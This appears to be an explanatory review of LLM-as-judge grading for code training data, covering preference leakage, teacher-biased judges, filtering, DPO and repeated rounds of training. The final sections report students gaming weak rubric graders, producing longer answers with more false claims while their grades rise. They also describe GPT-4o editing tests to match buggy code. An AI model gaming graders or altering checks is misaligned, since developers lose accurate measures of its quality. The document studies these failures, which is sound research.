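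In a further test, another model rewrote the answers to remove one kind of surface feature at a time while keeping the meaning.

| Features removed | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Formatting | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Removing style or formatting roughly halved the leakage for the first pair but reduced it by less than a quarter for the second. The remaining leakage may come from the content of the answers or from features that survived the rewriting. Chen and colleagues saw a similar drop in self-preference when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in the same lively style, with Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score falling from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Neither experiment tested whether surface features matter more for small students than for large ones.

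Leakage was lowest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher for writing and programming. The judges graded programming answers as chatbot replies, without running any code, so explanations and layout could influence the verdict. This suggests that leakage is more likely to affect comment scores than functionality scores that developers check with tests.

Warning the grader to be impartial doesn't seem to help. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs involving GPT-4 and students trained on its outputs, such as Vicuna, and measured how much more often GPT-4 made mistakes in favour of the related model than against it. The gap was 17.8 points with the ordinary prompt and 18.3 with the warning. Reasoning first reduced it to 15.6, while paraphrasing, despite the results above, raised it to 18.7. The only method that reduced it substantially, to 7.3, estimated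 the bias from similar human-labelled pairs and then adjusted GPT-4's verdicts. To use this method for comments, a developer would need human ratings of comments by the related student and by an unrelated model.

### Judges trained on a teacher's verdicts

A grader can also learn favouritism in training. Large commercial models are expensive to use as graders, so developers often train a small open model on a large model's verdicts and explanations. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a grader trained this way can learn to overrate the large model's answers, which they call teacher preference bias.

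Researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B on GPT-4's verdicts and another on GPT-3.5's verdicts on the same pairs of answers. They then tested both on pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written a bad answer and another model had written a better one. The untrained Mistral chose the better answer only 32% of the time, because the bad answers were designed to look good. The copy trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts chose it 27% of the time, and the copy trained on GPT-4's verdicts 18%. On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with human votes, both trained copies were about 70% accurate, so an ordinary test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

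Some of the bias came from the explanations. When Liu and colleagues kept only training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same answer, the judge trained on GPT-4's explanations still did worse, at 18% compared with 23%. GPT-4's explanations often praised depth and detail, which are typical of its own answers. The trained judges did the same and failed to notice when answers were off topic.

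The remedy adds a second, cheaper model, the assistant, which has no special preference for GPT-4's answers. The assistant judges the same pairs, and the researchers train a scoring model on the pairs where both models agree. They discard training pairs in which the scoring model doesn't favour GPT-4's choice by a large enough margin. Next, the assistant lists the serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's explanation to account for them. Finally, the researchers train the small judge on the remaining pairs and the new explanations.

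| Training of the small judge | GPT-4's bad answers | MT-Bench | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's verdicts | 18% | 70% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts | 36% | 72% | 70% |
| Both, using the remedy | 37% | 72% | 75% |

With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy on GPT-4's bad answers reached 39%, so even the best judge was wrong about most of these pairs, which is worse than guessing. Using Qwen's verdicts alone removed almost as much bias as the full remedy, but the full remedy kept GPT-4's better judgement on some other tests, such as UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions.

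None of these tests focused on code. For functionality, developers can avoid the problem by training the judge on test results, as Crupi, Tufano and Bavota did with their small judges. The labels then don't depend on any model's preferences, although the judge may still learn patterns typical of the models that wrote the programs. Tests can't label comments, so a small judge of comments needs human ratings or verdicts from more than one model.

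### Graders from other families

The simplest precaution is to use a grader that is unrelated to the teacher. Leakage was only 2.8% between different series of the same family, which suggests that a more distant relationship reduces the bias. But the graders in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker than the teachers. They may have favoured the related students less because they were worse at telling answers apart.

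A grader from another company may also share the teacher's preferences, as GPT-4o and Llama perhaps did. Some errors seem to be common to most models. The eight graders in the study by Crupi and colleagues came from three families, and all overrated code by models and underrated code by people, so replacing one with another would have changed only the size of the error.

A mixed panel also reduces the bias without removing it. Suppose two students are equally good, and a grader related to the first chooses that student's answers 60% of the time. Two unrelated graders choose each student's answers half the time, and all three verdicts are independent. In a majority vote, the related grader decides the result only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. The panel therefore chooses the first student's answers 55% of the time, which halves the bias from 10 percentage points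 to 5.

| Graders that lean towards the first student | How often a panel of three chooses its answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 60% |
| All three | 65% |

If two of the three graders share the bias, the panel is no better than one biased grader, and if all three share it, voting makes the bias worse. This could happen with models from three companies if all three give higher scores to long docstrings. The results of the studies described earlier are mixed. In one, the judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels, which suggests shared errors. In another, a mixed panel of small judges matched human judgments better than one large judge did.

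Developers can choose panel members by comparing their mistakes on a sample with known answers. For functionality, they would run tests on programs by the student and by an unrelated model of similar ability, then calculate each grader's bias coefficient for both. If one grader overrates the student much more than it overrates the other model, and the other graders don't, leakage is a likely cause. For comments, people would have to rate both models' comments without knowing which model wrote them.

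## How are grades used to choose training data, and does it help?

A grade affects the student only when developers use it to decide what the student trains on. They can keep every program above a cutoff, keep the best of several attempts, train on pairs of better and worse programs, or rewrite the programs that score badly. If there are too many programs to grade, they can train a small model to imitate the grader. All of these methods are in use, but it is less certain how much the grades contribute. In controlled comparisons judged by tests, the gain from grading ranged from almost nothing to about six percentage points, and rewriting code helped more than filtering it.

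### Keeping everything above a cutoff

The grader in the earlier example accepts 84% of correct programs and 23% of faulty ones. How good a training set it produces depends heavily on the student. With the symbols from the pass-rate formula ($\theta$ for the share of programs that are correct, $q_1$ and $q_0$ for the shares of correct and faulty programs that the grader judges correctly),

$$\text{share of kept programs that are correct} = \frac{q_1\theta}{q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)}$$

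The table applies this to three students who each write 100 programs. The last column is for an imaginary stricter grader that accepts only 60% of correct programs and 5% of faulty ones.

| Student's programs that are correct | Correct programs kept | Faulty programs kept | Share of kept programs that are correct | Same share with the stricter grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50.4 | 9.2 | 85% | 95% |
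| 30 | 25.2 | 16.1 | 61% | 84% |
| 10 | 8.4 | 20.7 | 29% | 57% |

The grader multiplies the ratio of correct to faulty programs by 0.84 / 0.23, or about 3.7, for every student model. If a student writes one correct program for every nine faulty ones, its training set will therefore still be mostly faulty. The stricter grader multiplies the ratio by 12, but it keeps only about 10 of the weakest student's 100 programs instead of 29, so that student has to write nearly three times as many to fill the same training set.

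An overall average can hide the same problem within one training set. Suppose half the tasks are easy and the student gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 10% right. Of the programs the first grader keeps, 79% are correct overall, but only 29% are correct on the hard tasks. Those tasks supply 90% of the faulty programs in the training set. They also make up only about a quarter of the kept programs, despite being half of the original tasks.

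Meta's Llama 3 filter kept only code that the grader gave full marks for correctness and style. At first, this made the trained model worse on standard benchmarks, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of difficult tasks. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest tasks until the grader gave them full marks. Meta reported that this balanced quality and difficulty, but didn't publish figures for the drop in performance or the recovery.

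Revising an answer until the grader accepts it can leave in bugs that the grader can't detect, and each new version is another chance for the grader to make a mistake. *Seed-Coder* also lost hard examples when it discarded answers with low correctness scores, but it used tests to recover them. A model wrote a solution and unit tests for it, ran both in a sandbox, and revised the solution until it passed or no attempts remained. The model could still write a wrong test, but running the code gave it information that it couldn't get by rereading its answer.

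Developers with two graders have to decide whether a program needs approval from both. For its general fine-tuning data, Meta used a reward model (a model trained on human choices to score answers) alongside grades from Llama 3. The two often disagreed, and Meta kept an example if either rated it highly, because this found the most good examples, though it also lets in more bad ones. Suppose two graders have the error rates above and make their mistakes independently, and the student model's programs are correct 30% of the time. Keeping every program that either grader accepts would give a training set that is 51% correct, which is worse than using one grader, while keeping only those that both accept would raise this to 85%. Meta's rule makes sense when good examples are scarce, but is a poor choice when the student model can easily write more programs.

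### Keeping the best of several attempts

A cutoff leaves some tasks with no example. Researchers can instead have the student attempt each task several times and keep the attempt with the highest grade, which is called best-of-n selection or rejection sampling. For Llama 3, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and used its reward model to select one.

How much this helps depends on the number of attempts and on the correlation between grades and real quality. Suppose both follow a bell curve, and measure them in standard deviations from the student's average. If the correlation is $\rho$, a program whose grade is 2 standard deviations above average has a quality that is, on average, $2\rho$ above average. The expected gain from keeping the best of $n$ attempts is then

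$$\text{gain} = \rho \times E[\text{highest of } n \text{ grades}]$$

The highest of 16 grades is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the sample with that grade raises expected quality by 1.77 standard deviations if the grader is perfect, and by 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 if its grades have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality.

| Attempts per task | Perfect grader | Correlation of 0.6 | Correlation of 0.3 |
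|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 0.70 |

Four attempts with a perfect grader give about the same gain as 16 with the 0.6 grader. More attempts can make up for a mediocre grader, but each extra attempt adds less than the one before.

The correlation in this formula must be measured across attempts at the same task, since a grader that can only tell easy tasks from hard ones can still have a fairly high correlation over a whole dataset. Tied top grades reduce the gain, because the choice among them is random.

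The bell curve suits comments better than functionality, because a program either does what the task asked or doesn't. With a yes-or-no grader, extra attempts soon stop helping. If the weaker model writes a correct program 30% of the time and developers pick at random among the programs the grader accepts, the chosen program is correct 61% of the time with either 16 or 160 attempts.

The problem is worse for tasks that the student can't solve at all. If all 16 attempts are faulty and the grader has a 23% chance of wrongly accepting each one, there is a 98% chance that it accepts at least one. More attempts make this more likely. Best-of-n selection can therefore put a wrong answer in the training set for nearly every task beyond the student's ability, and the wrong answers it picks are the ones that look most correct to the grader. Developers can reduce the damage by leaving out tasks on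 which the grader accepts only one or two of the 16 attempts, but they will also lose some hard tasks that the student did occasionally solve.

### Training on better and worse programs

Fine-tuning on good programs doesn't show the student what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method from the preference leakage experiments, does so by making the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

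$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the chosen program and $y^-$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability that the student writes a given program, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before DPO began. $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the earlier formula for self-preference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison with the original student counts.

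At the start, the student and the original are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the chosen program twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Meta used for Llama 3. It would fall by the same amount if the chosen program were faulty and the rejected one correct. The formula also leaves out the gap between the grades, so a pair graded 5 and 1 counts the same as a pair graded 4 and 3.

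Even a decent grader produces many pairs that teach nothing about functionality. Take the student who is right 30% of the time, and pair each accepted program with a rejected one for the same task:

| Chosen program | Rejected program | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Faulty | 56% |
| Faulty | Correct | 3% |
| Faulty | Faulty | 36% |
| Correct | Correct | 5% |

In only 3% of the pairs did the grader reject the more correct program. But in 41%, the two programs are equally right or wrong, so something other than correctness must explain the grader's choice. It could be chance, a confident comment or a familiar layout. If the same feature repeatedly influences the grader, DPO will train the student to reproduce it.

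Weyssow, Kamanda and Sahraoui (2024), in *CodeUltraFeedback*, used DPO to train a student model, CodeLlama-7B, on a grader's preferences in code. He and colleagues described this project as improving both style and correctness, but its detailed results are less encouraging. The dataset has 10,000 programming instructions, divided equally among five preferences: following instructions, explanation, efficiency, readability and coding style. Functionality isn't one of them. For each instruction, four models picked at random from a group of 14 each wrote an answer. GPT-3.5 then graded all four in a single prompt, from 1 to 5, on the preference assigned to that instruction.

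The readability rubric is mostly about comments. It covers whether they are clear, short, relevant and easy for people of different backgrounds to follow, and the top score requires comprehensive documentation. The highest-graded and lowest-graded answers to each instruction formed a training pair. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the best average grades, but a model other than these two wrote the highest-graded answer for 73% of the instructions, so the student wasn't simply copying one model.

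The researchers kept 500 instructions for evaluation and trained CodeLlama-7B on pairs from the other 9,500. Before that training, they gave one version of the model ordinary fine-tuning on roughly 100,000 separate examples written by GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo then graded each version from 1 to 10, using the same reference answers, and the researchers also ran the HumanEval tests.

| Version of CodeLlama-7B | GPT-3.5's grade | GPT-4-Turbo's grade | HumanEval problems solved in one attempt |
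|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.46 | 4.72 | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4's examples | 5.83 | 5.84 | 51.2% |
| DPO alone | 6.79 | 5.08 | – |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 | 43.1% |

GPT-3.5 chose the pairs used for DPO. Adding DPO to the fine-tuned student raised its grade from GPT-3.5 by 1.25 points, but its grade from GPT-4-Turbo by only 0.01. The student had apparently learned mostly what earns high grades from GPT-3.5 in particular.

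GPT-4-Turbo may not be neutral either. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's examples raised the student's grade by 1.12 points when GPT-4-Turbo was the grader, but by only 0.37 when GPT-3.5 was. Each grader's scores rose more after the training that it or a closely related model had supplied, which is consistent with preference leakage. People didn't rate the answers, so it isn't clear which grader was closer to a programmer's opinion.

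The tests are a more independent measure of functionality. DPO lowered the fine-tuned student's HumanEval score by eight percentage points, although the score stayed above the original model's. Most of the improvement in correctness therefore came from examples written by a stronger model, and the grade-based training undid some of it. DPO on its own, however, raised the share of problems that the student solved at least once in ten attempts from 60% to 81%, perhaps because many of the chosen answers came from models that were better at programming than CodeLlama-7B.

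Developers can also use tests to choose the pairs. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from Verification*, did this for Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. GPT-4o wrote a set of tests for each design, a fine-tuned student wrote two programs, and the one that passed more tests became the chosen one. The researchers dropped pairs in which either program failed to compile. They started with 6,704 designs and ended up with only about 1,800 to 2,300 pairs per student, so this method needs many tasks.

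The students became better at writing working Verilog on every benchmark in the study, across several model families. Wang and colleagues also report that ordinary fine-tuning on verified programs didn't help as much as DPO. However, when the dataset's original program failed a test, GPT-4o changed the test to match the program. A bug in the original could therefore become the expected behaviour, and a student's program without the bug would lose the comparison.

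This project still used grades to choose data for fine-tuning before DPO. Commercial models had sorted a Verilog collection into six levels of quality, and the researchers fine-tuned their student models on only the top two, about 87,000 of 692,000 entries. Using rough grades for a first cut and tests for the finer choice is a reasonable way to combine them.

### Training a cheaper scorer

Some datasets are so large that grading all of them with a strong model takes too much computing. For *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B grade about 21 million Python files. This took an estimated 19,477 hours of computing on H100 chips, roughly 12 times as many as training a model on the result. Many developers therefore have the strong model grade a sample and train a much smaller model to predict its grades for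 the rest.

How accurately a small scorer copies the grader matters less than how accurate the grades are, but both affect the result because the correlations multiply. If the scorer's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the grader's scores, and those scores have a correlation of 0.6 with quality, the scorer's correlation with quality will be about 0.48, assuming its own mistakes are unrelated to quality. In the best-of-16 example, the expected gain would fall from 1.06 standard deviations to 0.85.

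In the *Seed-Coder* filter, a large example, DeepSeek-V2-Chat graded a sample of files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, and gave each file one overall score. A reasonable number of comments and docstrings counted towards readability. Logical errors were one item under reusability, so a tidy file with a serious bug could probably still score well. The prompt reserved a score of zero for files that were mostly data, settings or automatically generated code.

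The small scorer, which had 1.3 billion parameters, differed from DeepSeek's grades by an average of 0.91 points out of 10 on 1,178 test files. When every grade counted equally, however common it was, the average error rose to 1.37. The scorer had particular trouble recognising files that deserved a zero. These figures measure only how well it imitated DeepSeek, so they don't show how well it recognised good code. Still, a rough scorer is good enough for dropping the worst tenth of the files.

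When the team applied a similar method to web pages about code, the grader gave online shops and documentation sites high scores for their neat, regular layout, and gave forums low scores despite their useful discussions. The team corrected for this by setting a separate cutoff for each kind of site. The same correction could work for programs. For instance, if a grader undervalues short scripts, developers can choose the best scripts and the best larger programs separately.

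The *Seed-Coder* team gave comments more weight in a later stage of training. They trained another small classifier to find especially good code, and the examples of code to reject included files that had high quality scores but no comments or docstrings. A high overall score therefore didn't guarantee that a program had any comments. This fits the finding that removing comments often barely changes a language model's readability score.

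Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoVCoder*, used an even simpler scorer for Verilog. They collected about a million pieces of code from GitHub and had GPT-3.5 grade 15,000 of them from 0 to 10 for educational value. They told GPT-3.5 to act as "a strict teacher" and consider readability, modular design, efficiency, scalability and robustness. The prompt didn't mention correctness, and it requested only the score, so GPT-3.5 couldn't reason first. They then trained a small scorer on these grades and kept the code it scored above 6.5, about 22% of the collection.

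Training on the selected code helped all three student models. The table shows the share of problems they solved in one attempt on a benchmark with human-written task descriptions. GPT-3.5 wrote the problems and solutions in the second kind of training data, and the researchers checked them by running the code.

| Student | No extra training | Graded GitHub code | Tested GPT-3.5 examples | Both |
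|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.7% | 28.5% | 39.2% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 30.8% | 34.8% | 45.5% | 45.1% |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 23.2% | 32.7% | 45.5% | 46.2% |

The tested examples helped much more, and adding the graded code to them made little further difference. They also had the advantage of sharing the benchmark's format, a problem followed by a solution. Gao and colleagues didn't train a student on unfiltered or randomly chosen GitHub code, so it's unclear how much of the gain in the third column, if any, came from the strict-teacher prompt rather than from seeing more Verilog.

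### Grades against simpler filters

*AlpaGasus* (2023) used ChatGPT to grade the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5 out of 5. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on these examples to one trained on the full set and to one trained on a random selection of the same size. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) weakened this evidence for grading by training a model on just the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. GPT-4 preferred that model to AlpaGasus.

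A language model judged both comparisons, and its bias toward long answers may explain part of the second result. Even so, if selecting training data by word count can work as well as selecting it by a grader's scores, then beating a random selection doesn't show that the grader detected anything subtle.

For code, researchers can use tests to measure the result. Fujii and colleagues did this while building SwallowCode, a collection of Python files from GitHub. They first removed the files with syntax errors, about 10% of the total. Next, they ran pylint, a linter that rates Python files out of 10, and dropped everything below 7, which removed another third. They then tried Llama-3.3-70B as a grader, with ten criteria for readable code and a cutoff of 6.

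The linter filter penalized comments to remove files that were mostly text. The researchers multiplied each file's rating by 1 minus the share of its tokens that were comments. A file rated 8 in which a fifth of the tokens are comments drops to 6.4 and fails. The calculation treats a comment line as one token, however long it is, and doesn't count docstrings as comments. The researchers also switched off pylint's warnings about functions without docstrings. Comments therefore hardly ever helped a file pass the linter filter, whereas two of the ten criteria for the Llama grader rewarded good comments.

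To compare the filters, Fujii and colleagues continued training Llama-3.1-8B with each version of the collection, keeping the amount of training and all other data the same. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but more thorough tests.

| Python files used | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| Syntax errors removed | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| Linter filter added | 39.5% | 33.2% |
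| Linter filter and model's grades | 39.5% | 34.0% |
| Linter filter, then rewritten for style | 48.6% | 41.1% |

Adding the model's grades to the linter filter did not change the HumanEval score and changed the HumanEval+ score by less than one point. That change is within the noise, since the HumanEval+ score with only the linter filter moved by two points between 30 and 40 billion tokens of training. The researchers dropped the grader because it wasn't worth the cost.

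Grades could still be useful despite this result. The linter had already removed the messiest files, and the grader's criteria covered many of the same things, such as names, formatting and structure. The grader was not asked directly whether the code did what it was meant to do, which is what HumanEval measures. The grades may also have improved things the tests can't detect, such as the trained model's comments. But grading style after running a linter does little to make the trained model better at programming.

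*SCoder* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a larger benefit when the grader chose among alternatives for the same task. A small model read a piece of code and wrote a programming problem and solution inspired by it. For each piece of code, the researchers collected several candidates from versions of the model saved at different stages of its training. A scorer rated each candidate from 0 to 9 on several aspects, including whether the solution fits the problem, and the researchers kept the best one. After filtering the selected candidates further, they trained the small model on these outputs of its own and then used it to write the training data for a separate coding model.

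Zhang and colleagues determined how much each aspect counted by experiment, rather than letting the scorer decide. They trained a coding model on different datasets, tested it each time, and used a form of linear regression to find the weights that best predicted the test results from the datasets' average scores. These weights worked better than a simple average of the aspects or the scorer's own overall score.

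The table shows the results without the scoring step, with everything else unchanged, for two sizes of the small model that wrote the data. All four benchmarks use tests.

| Size of data-writing model | Scoring step | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Included | 78.7% | 79.1% | 21.4% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | Removed | 72.3% | 76.7% | 19.9% | 45.5% |
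| 14 billion | Included | 80.5% | 81.0% | 22.2% | 49.2% |
| 14 billion | Removed | 74.9% | 75.8% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Scoring helped on every benchmark, by 1.4 to 6.4 points. This is the best evidence here that grades can help a student model write code that works. But the researchers used test results to set the weight of each aspect, so an aspect that the scorer rated inaccurately, or that had nothing to do with writing working code, would have received little weight. Raw grades probably wouldn't produce the same gain.

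Zhang and colleagues also offer weaker evidence. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo grade 100 of their own examples and 100 from a widely used dataset, and their own scored higher on all ten aspects. But the grading prompt was the one they had used to select training data, and data chosen with a rubric will usually score well on that rubric, even if the graders are different models.

Tests remain the more direct filter for functionality. *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* (Arthur Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 50 projects, lists running the code as a separate family of filters alongside fixed rules, small classifiers and large language models. Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests why running the code matters. Training the largest model on its own programs didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then generated about a million coding examples and kept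 only those that passed a linter and model-written tests. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, and the model corrected them after seeing the errors.

A developer can test fairly cheaply whether grades add anything for a particular student by drawing four training sets of equal size from the same pool of the student's programs: a random set, the longest programs, programs that pass some tests, and the programs with the highest grades. The developer would then train a copy of the student on each set and check each copy's code with tests that weren't used in the selection. Each set should cover the same tasks so that differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. Evaluating comments would again require blind human ratings. Neither Weyssow and colleagues nor Fujii and colleagues did this, so their studies leave open whether grading produced comments that help a reader.

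### Rewriting instead of discarding

In the SwallowCode comparison, rewriting the files for style raised the HumanEval score by nine points, while selecting files by grade had not raised it. Llama-3.3-70B did both the grading and the rewriting. In the rewriting step, it assessed each file against the same ten criteria it used for grading, suggested improvements and wrote an improved version, often with new docstrings and clearer names. This took only 22% more computing than grading the files. A second round of rewriting made the files work on their own and replaced slow methods with faster ones, which added another five or six points.

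Much of this gain probably comes from the stronger model rewriting files rather than grading them, because rewriting can add some of that model's programming knowledge, while a filter can only choose among existing files. A model trained on the finished collection scored 17 points higher on HumanEval than one trained on Stack-Edu, which another team had selected with a small scorer trained on a Llama model's grades. The lead was ten points with Qwen2-7B as the student and less training.

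Rewriting can also pass the stronger model's habits and mistakes on to the student. After the first round, the student's score on MBPP fell by about ten points. Many MBPP tasks require a function with an unconventional name, such as `is_Power_Of_Two`. The student had learned to change such names to the usual Python style, so the tests couldn't find its functions. The researchers regarded this as a flaw in the benchmark and stopped using it, but a programmer who asks for a particular function name would also want the model to use it.

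The researchers also did not check whether the rewritten programs still worked correctly. In a sample of 100,000 files, fewer than 1% had syntax errors after each round, but code without syntax errors can still give wrong answers. The rewriting model will fix the student's median function if it detects that the function fails for even-length lists. Otherwise, it may add type hints and a longer docstring to a function that still returns 3 instead of 2.5, which will make the bug harder to spot.

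Meta graded comments indirectly, by how well Llama 3 could recreate the code from them. Llama 3 first wrote comments or an explanation for existing code, then tried to recreate the code from that text alone, a step called backtranslation. It then compared the new code with the original and graded how faithful it was, and Meta trained on the examples with the highest grades. Meta produced about 1.2 million examples of explanation, documentation, debugging and similar work in this way.

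The docstring "Get the result from the values" would do badly, because nobody could recreate a median function from it. The method might also expose the false docstring on the student's faulty function. Given "Return the median of a list of numbers", a good model would write a function that handles even-length lists correctly, so it wouldn't match the original. Developers could run both functions on the same inputs instead of asking a model to compare them.

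Backtranslation measures whether a comment is accurate and complete, but not whether it is pleasant to read. The easiest comment to turn back into code is one that describes every line, which most programmers would find tiresome. Backtranslation also can't reward a comment for explaining why the programmer chose a method, since that explanation may not help recreate the code. Developers would still need a separate grade for conciseness, and some human ratings to check that grade against.

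## What happens when the loop is repeated?

Whether further rounds of grading and fine-tuning help the student depends largely on whether the grader's mistakes are random or consistent.

### Three rounds of the median function

Suppose the student writes the median function 100 times. Thirty versions are correct, 16 fail only on lists with an even number of values, and 54 have other bugs. The grader never catches the even-length bug but always catches the others, and it rejects 16% of the correct versions at random. It therefore has the same error rates as before, accepting 84% of correct programs and 23% of faulty ones. Developers fine-tune the student on the accepted versions. For simplicity, assume that the student then exactly reproduces the mix in its training set.

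| Student | Correct | Even-length bug | Other bugs | Share the grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 16 | 54 | 41% |
| After round 1 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 90% |
| After round 2 | 57 | 43 | 0 | 91% |
| After round 3 | 53 | 47 | 0 | 92% |

The first round doubles the number of correct functions. The next two reduce it, because the grader accepts every function with the even-length bug but only 84% of the correct ones. The grades improve in every round, so a developer who looked only at them would miss the decline.

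If the grader had made its mistakes at random, with the same error rates, the share of correct functions would have risen to 61%, 85% and then 95%. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grade as the sum of three parts:

$$\text{grade} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The effects of bias in the scores build up when the loop is repeated, because the same programs are favoured in every round, whereas random noise mostly cancels out over many examples.

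The grader's measured reliability also goes out of date. It accepted 16 of the original student's 70 faulty functions, but it accepts all 39 faulty functions that the student writes after round 1. The grader hasn't changed, but the student has stopped making the mistakes that the grader could catch. Correcting the new pass rate of 90% with the old error rates would give an estimate of 110% correct, which is obviously wrong, but smaller changes would give a wrong estimate that is believable.

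By this point the scores have also bunched at the top, and the few remaining differences are misleading. After round 1, every function that the grader rejects is correct. If developers paired accepted functions with rejected ones for DPO, 43% of the pairs would train the model to prefer a faulty function to a correct one. A 10-point scale can have a similar problem once nearly every program gets a 9 or a 10, because the differences between those scores may be mostly noise or bias.

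### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the grade after real quality has stopped rising. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, then optimised a language model's answers to score well on the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

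For best-of-n selection, a simple formula fitted the real improvement:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's usual ones. $\alpha$ is how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how quickly the grader's errors offset that improvement. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, quality peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 attempts. Keeping the best of about 22,000 loses a quarter of the peak gain. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

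Under the bell-curve formula for best-of-n selection, each extra attempt helps less than the last but never does harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that simple random noise in the grades produces this pattern, so something else must cause the fall. They attribute it mainly to drift, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any that the reward model was trained to judge. For example, longer answers may be better within the ordinary range of lengths, but the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond that range.

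Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, were less prone to over-optimisation. A larger student gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and related methods, and correcting for length didn't prevent it.

### What students learned from model graders

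The experiments from 2022 used reward models, which output only a number. More recent work has used language models with written rubrics. The most detailed studies cover medical and scientific questions rather than code, but their rubrics resemble those for comments because there is no simple test for either the answers or the comments.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter student against either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the rubric criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and counted how many of those judgments a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

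With the weak grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the student trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the student trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

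Both graders wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. A grader of comments could easily do the same. If a criterion requires a docstring to give the return value and explain what happens with an empty list, a docstring that gives only the return value might still get credit.

A stronger grader didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubric itself was incomplete. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the student trained on medical questions with the stronger grader to the untrained model on 86% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78%. These are the average changes in their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

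| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The student learned to write much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. A comment rubric that gives points for describing parameters, return values and special cases, but takes none away for padding, would probably have the same effect. In the study by Katzy and colleagues, model graders already tended to flag missing detail and rarely flagged excess length.

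In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), students with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all earned 97% to 98% of the available reward on medical training questions late in training. On a harder set of medical questions, a stronger separate grader gave them 16%, 23% and 28% respectively. The training reward therefore couldn't distinguish the best of the three from the worst. The largest student's score from the separate grader peaked around step 240 of 600 and then declined, while the training grader's score on the same harder questions climbed to 72%. The student's answers had become less varied and more like templates.

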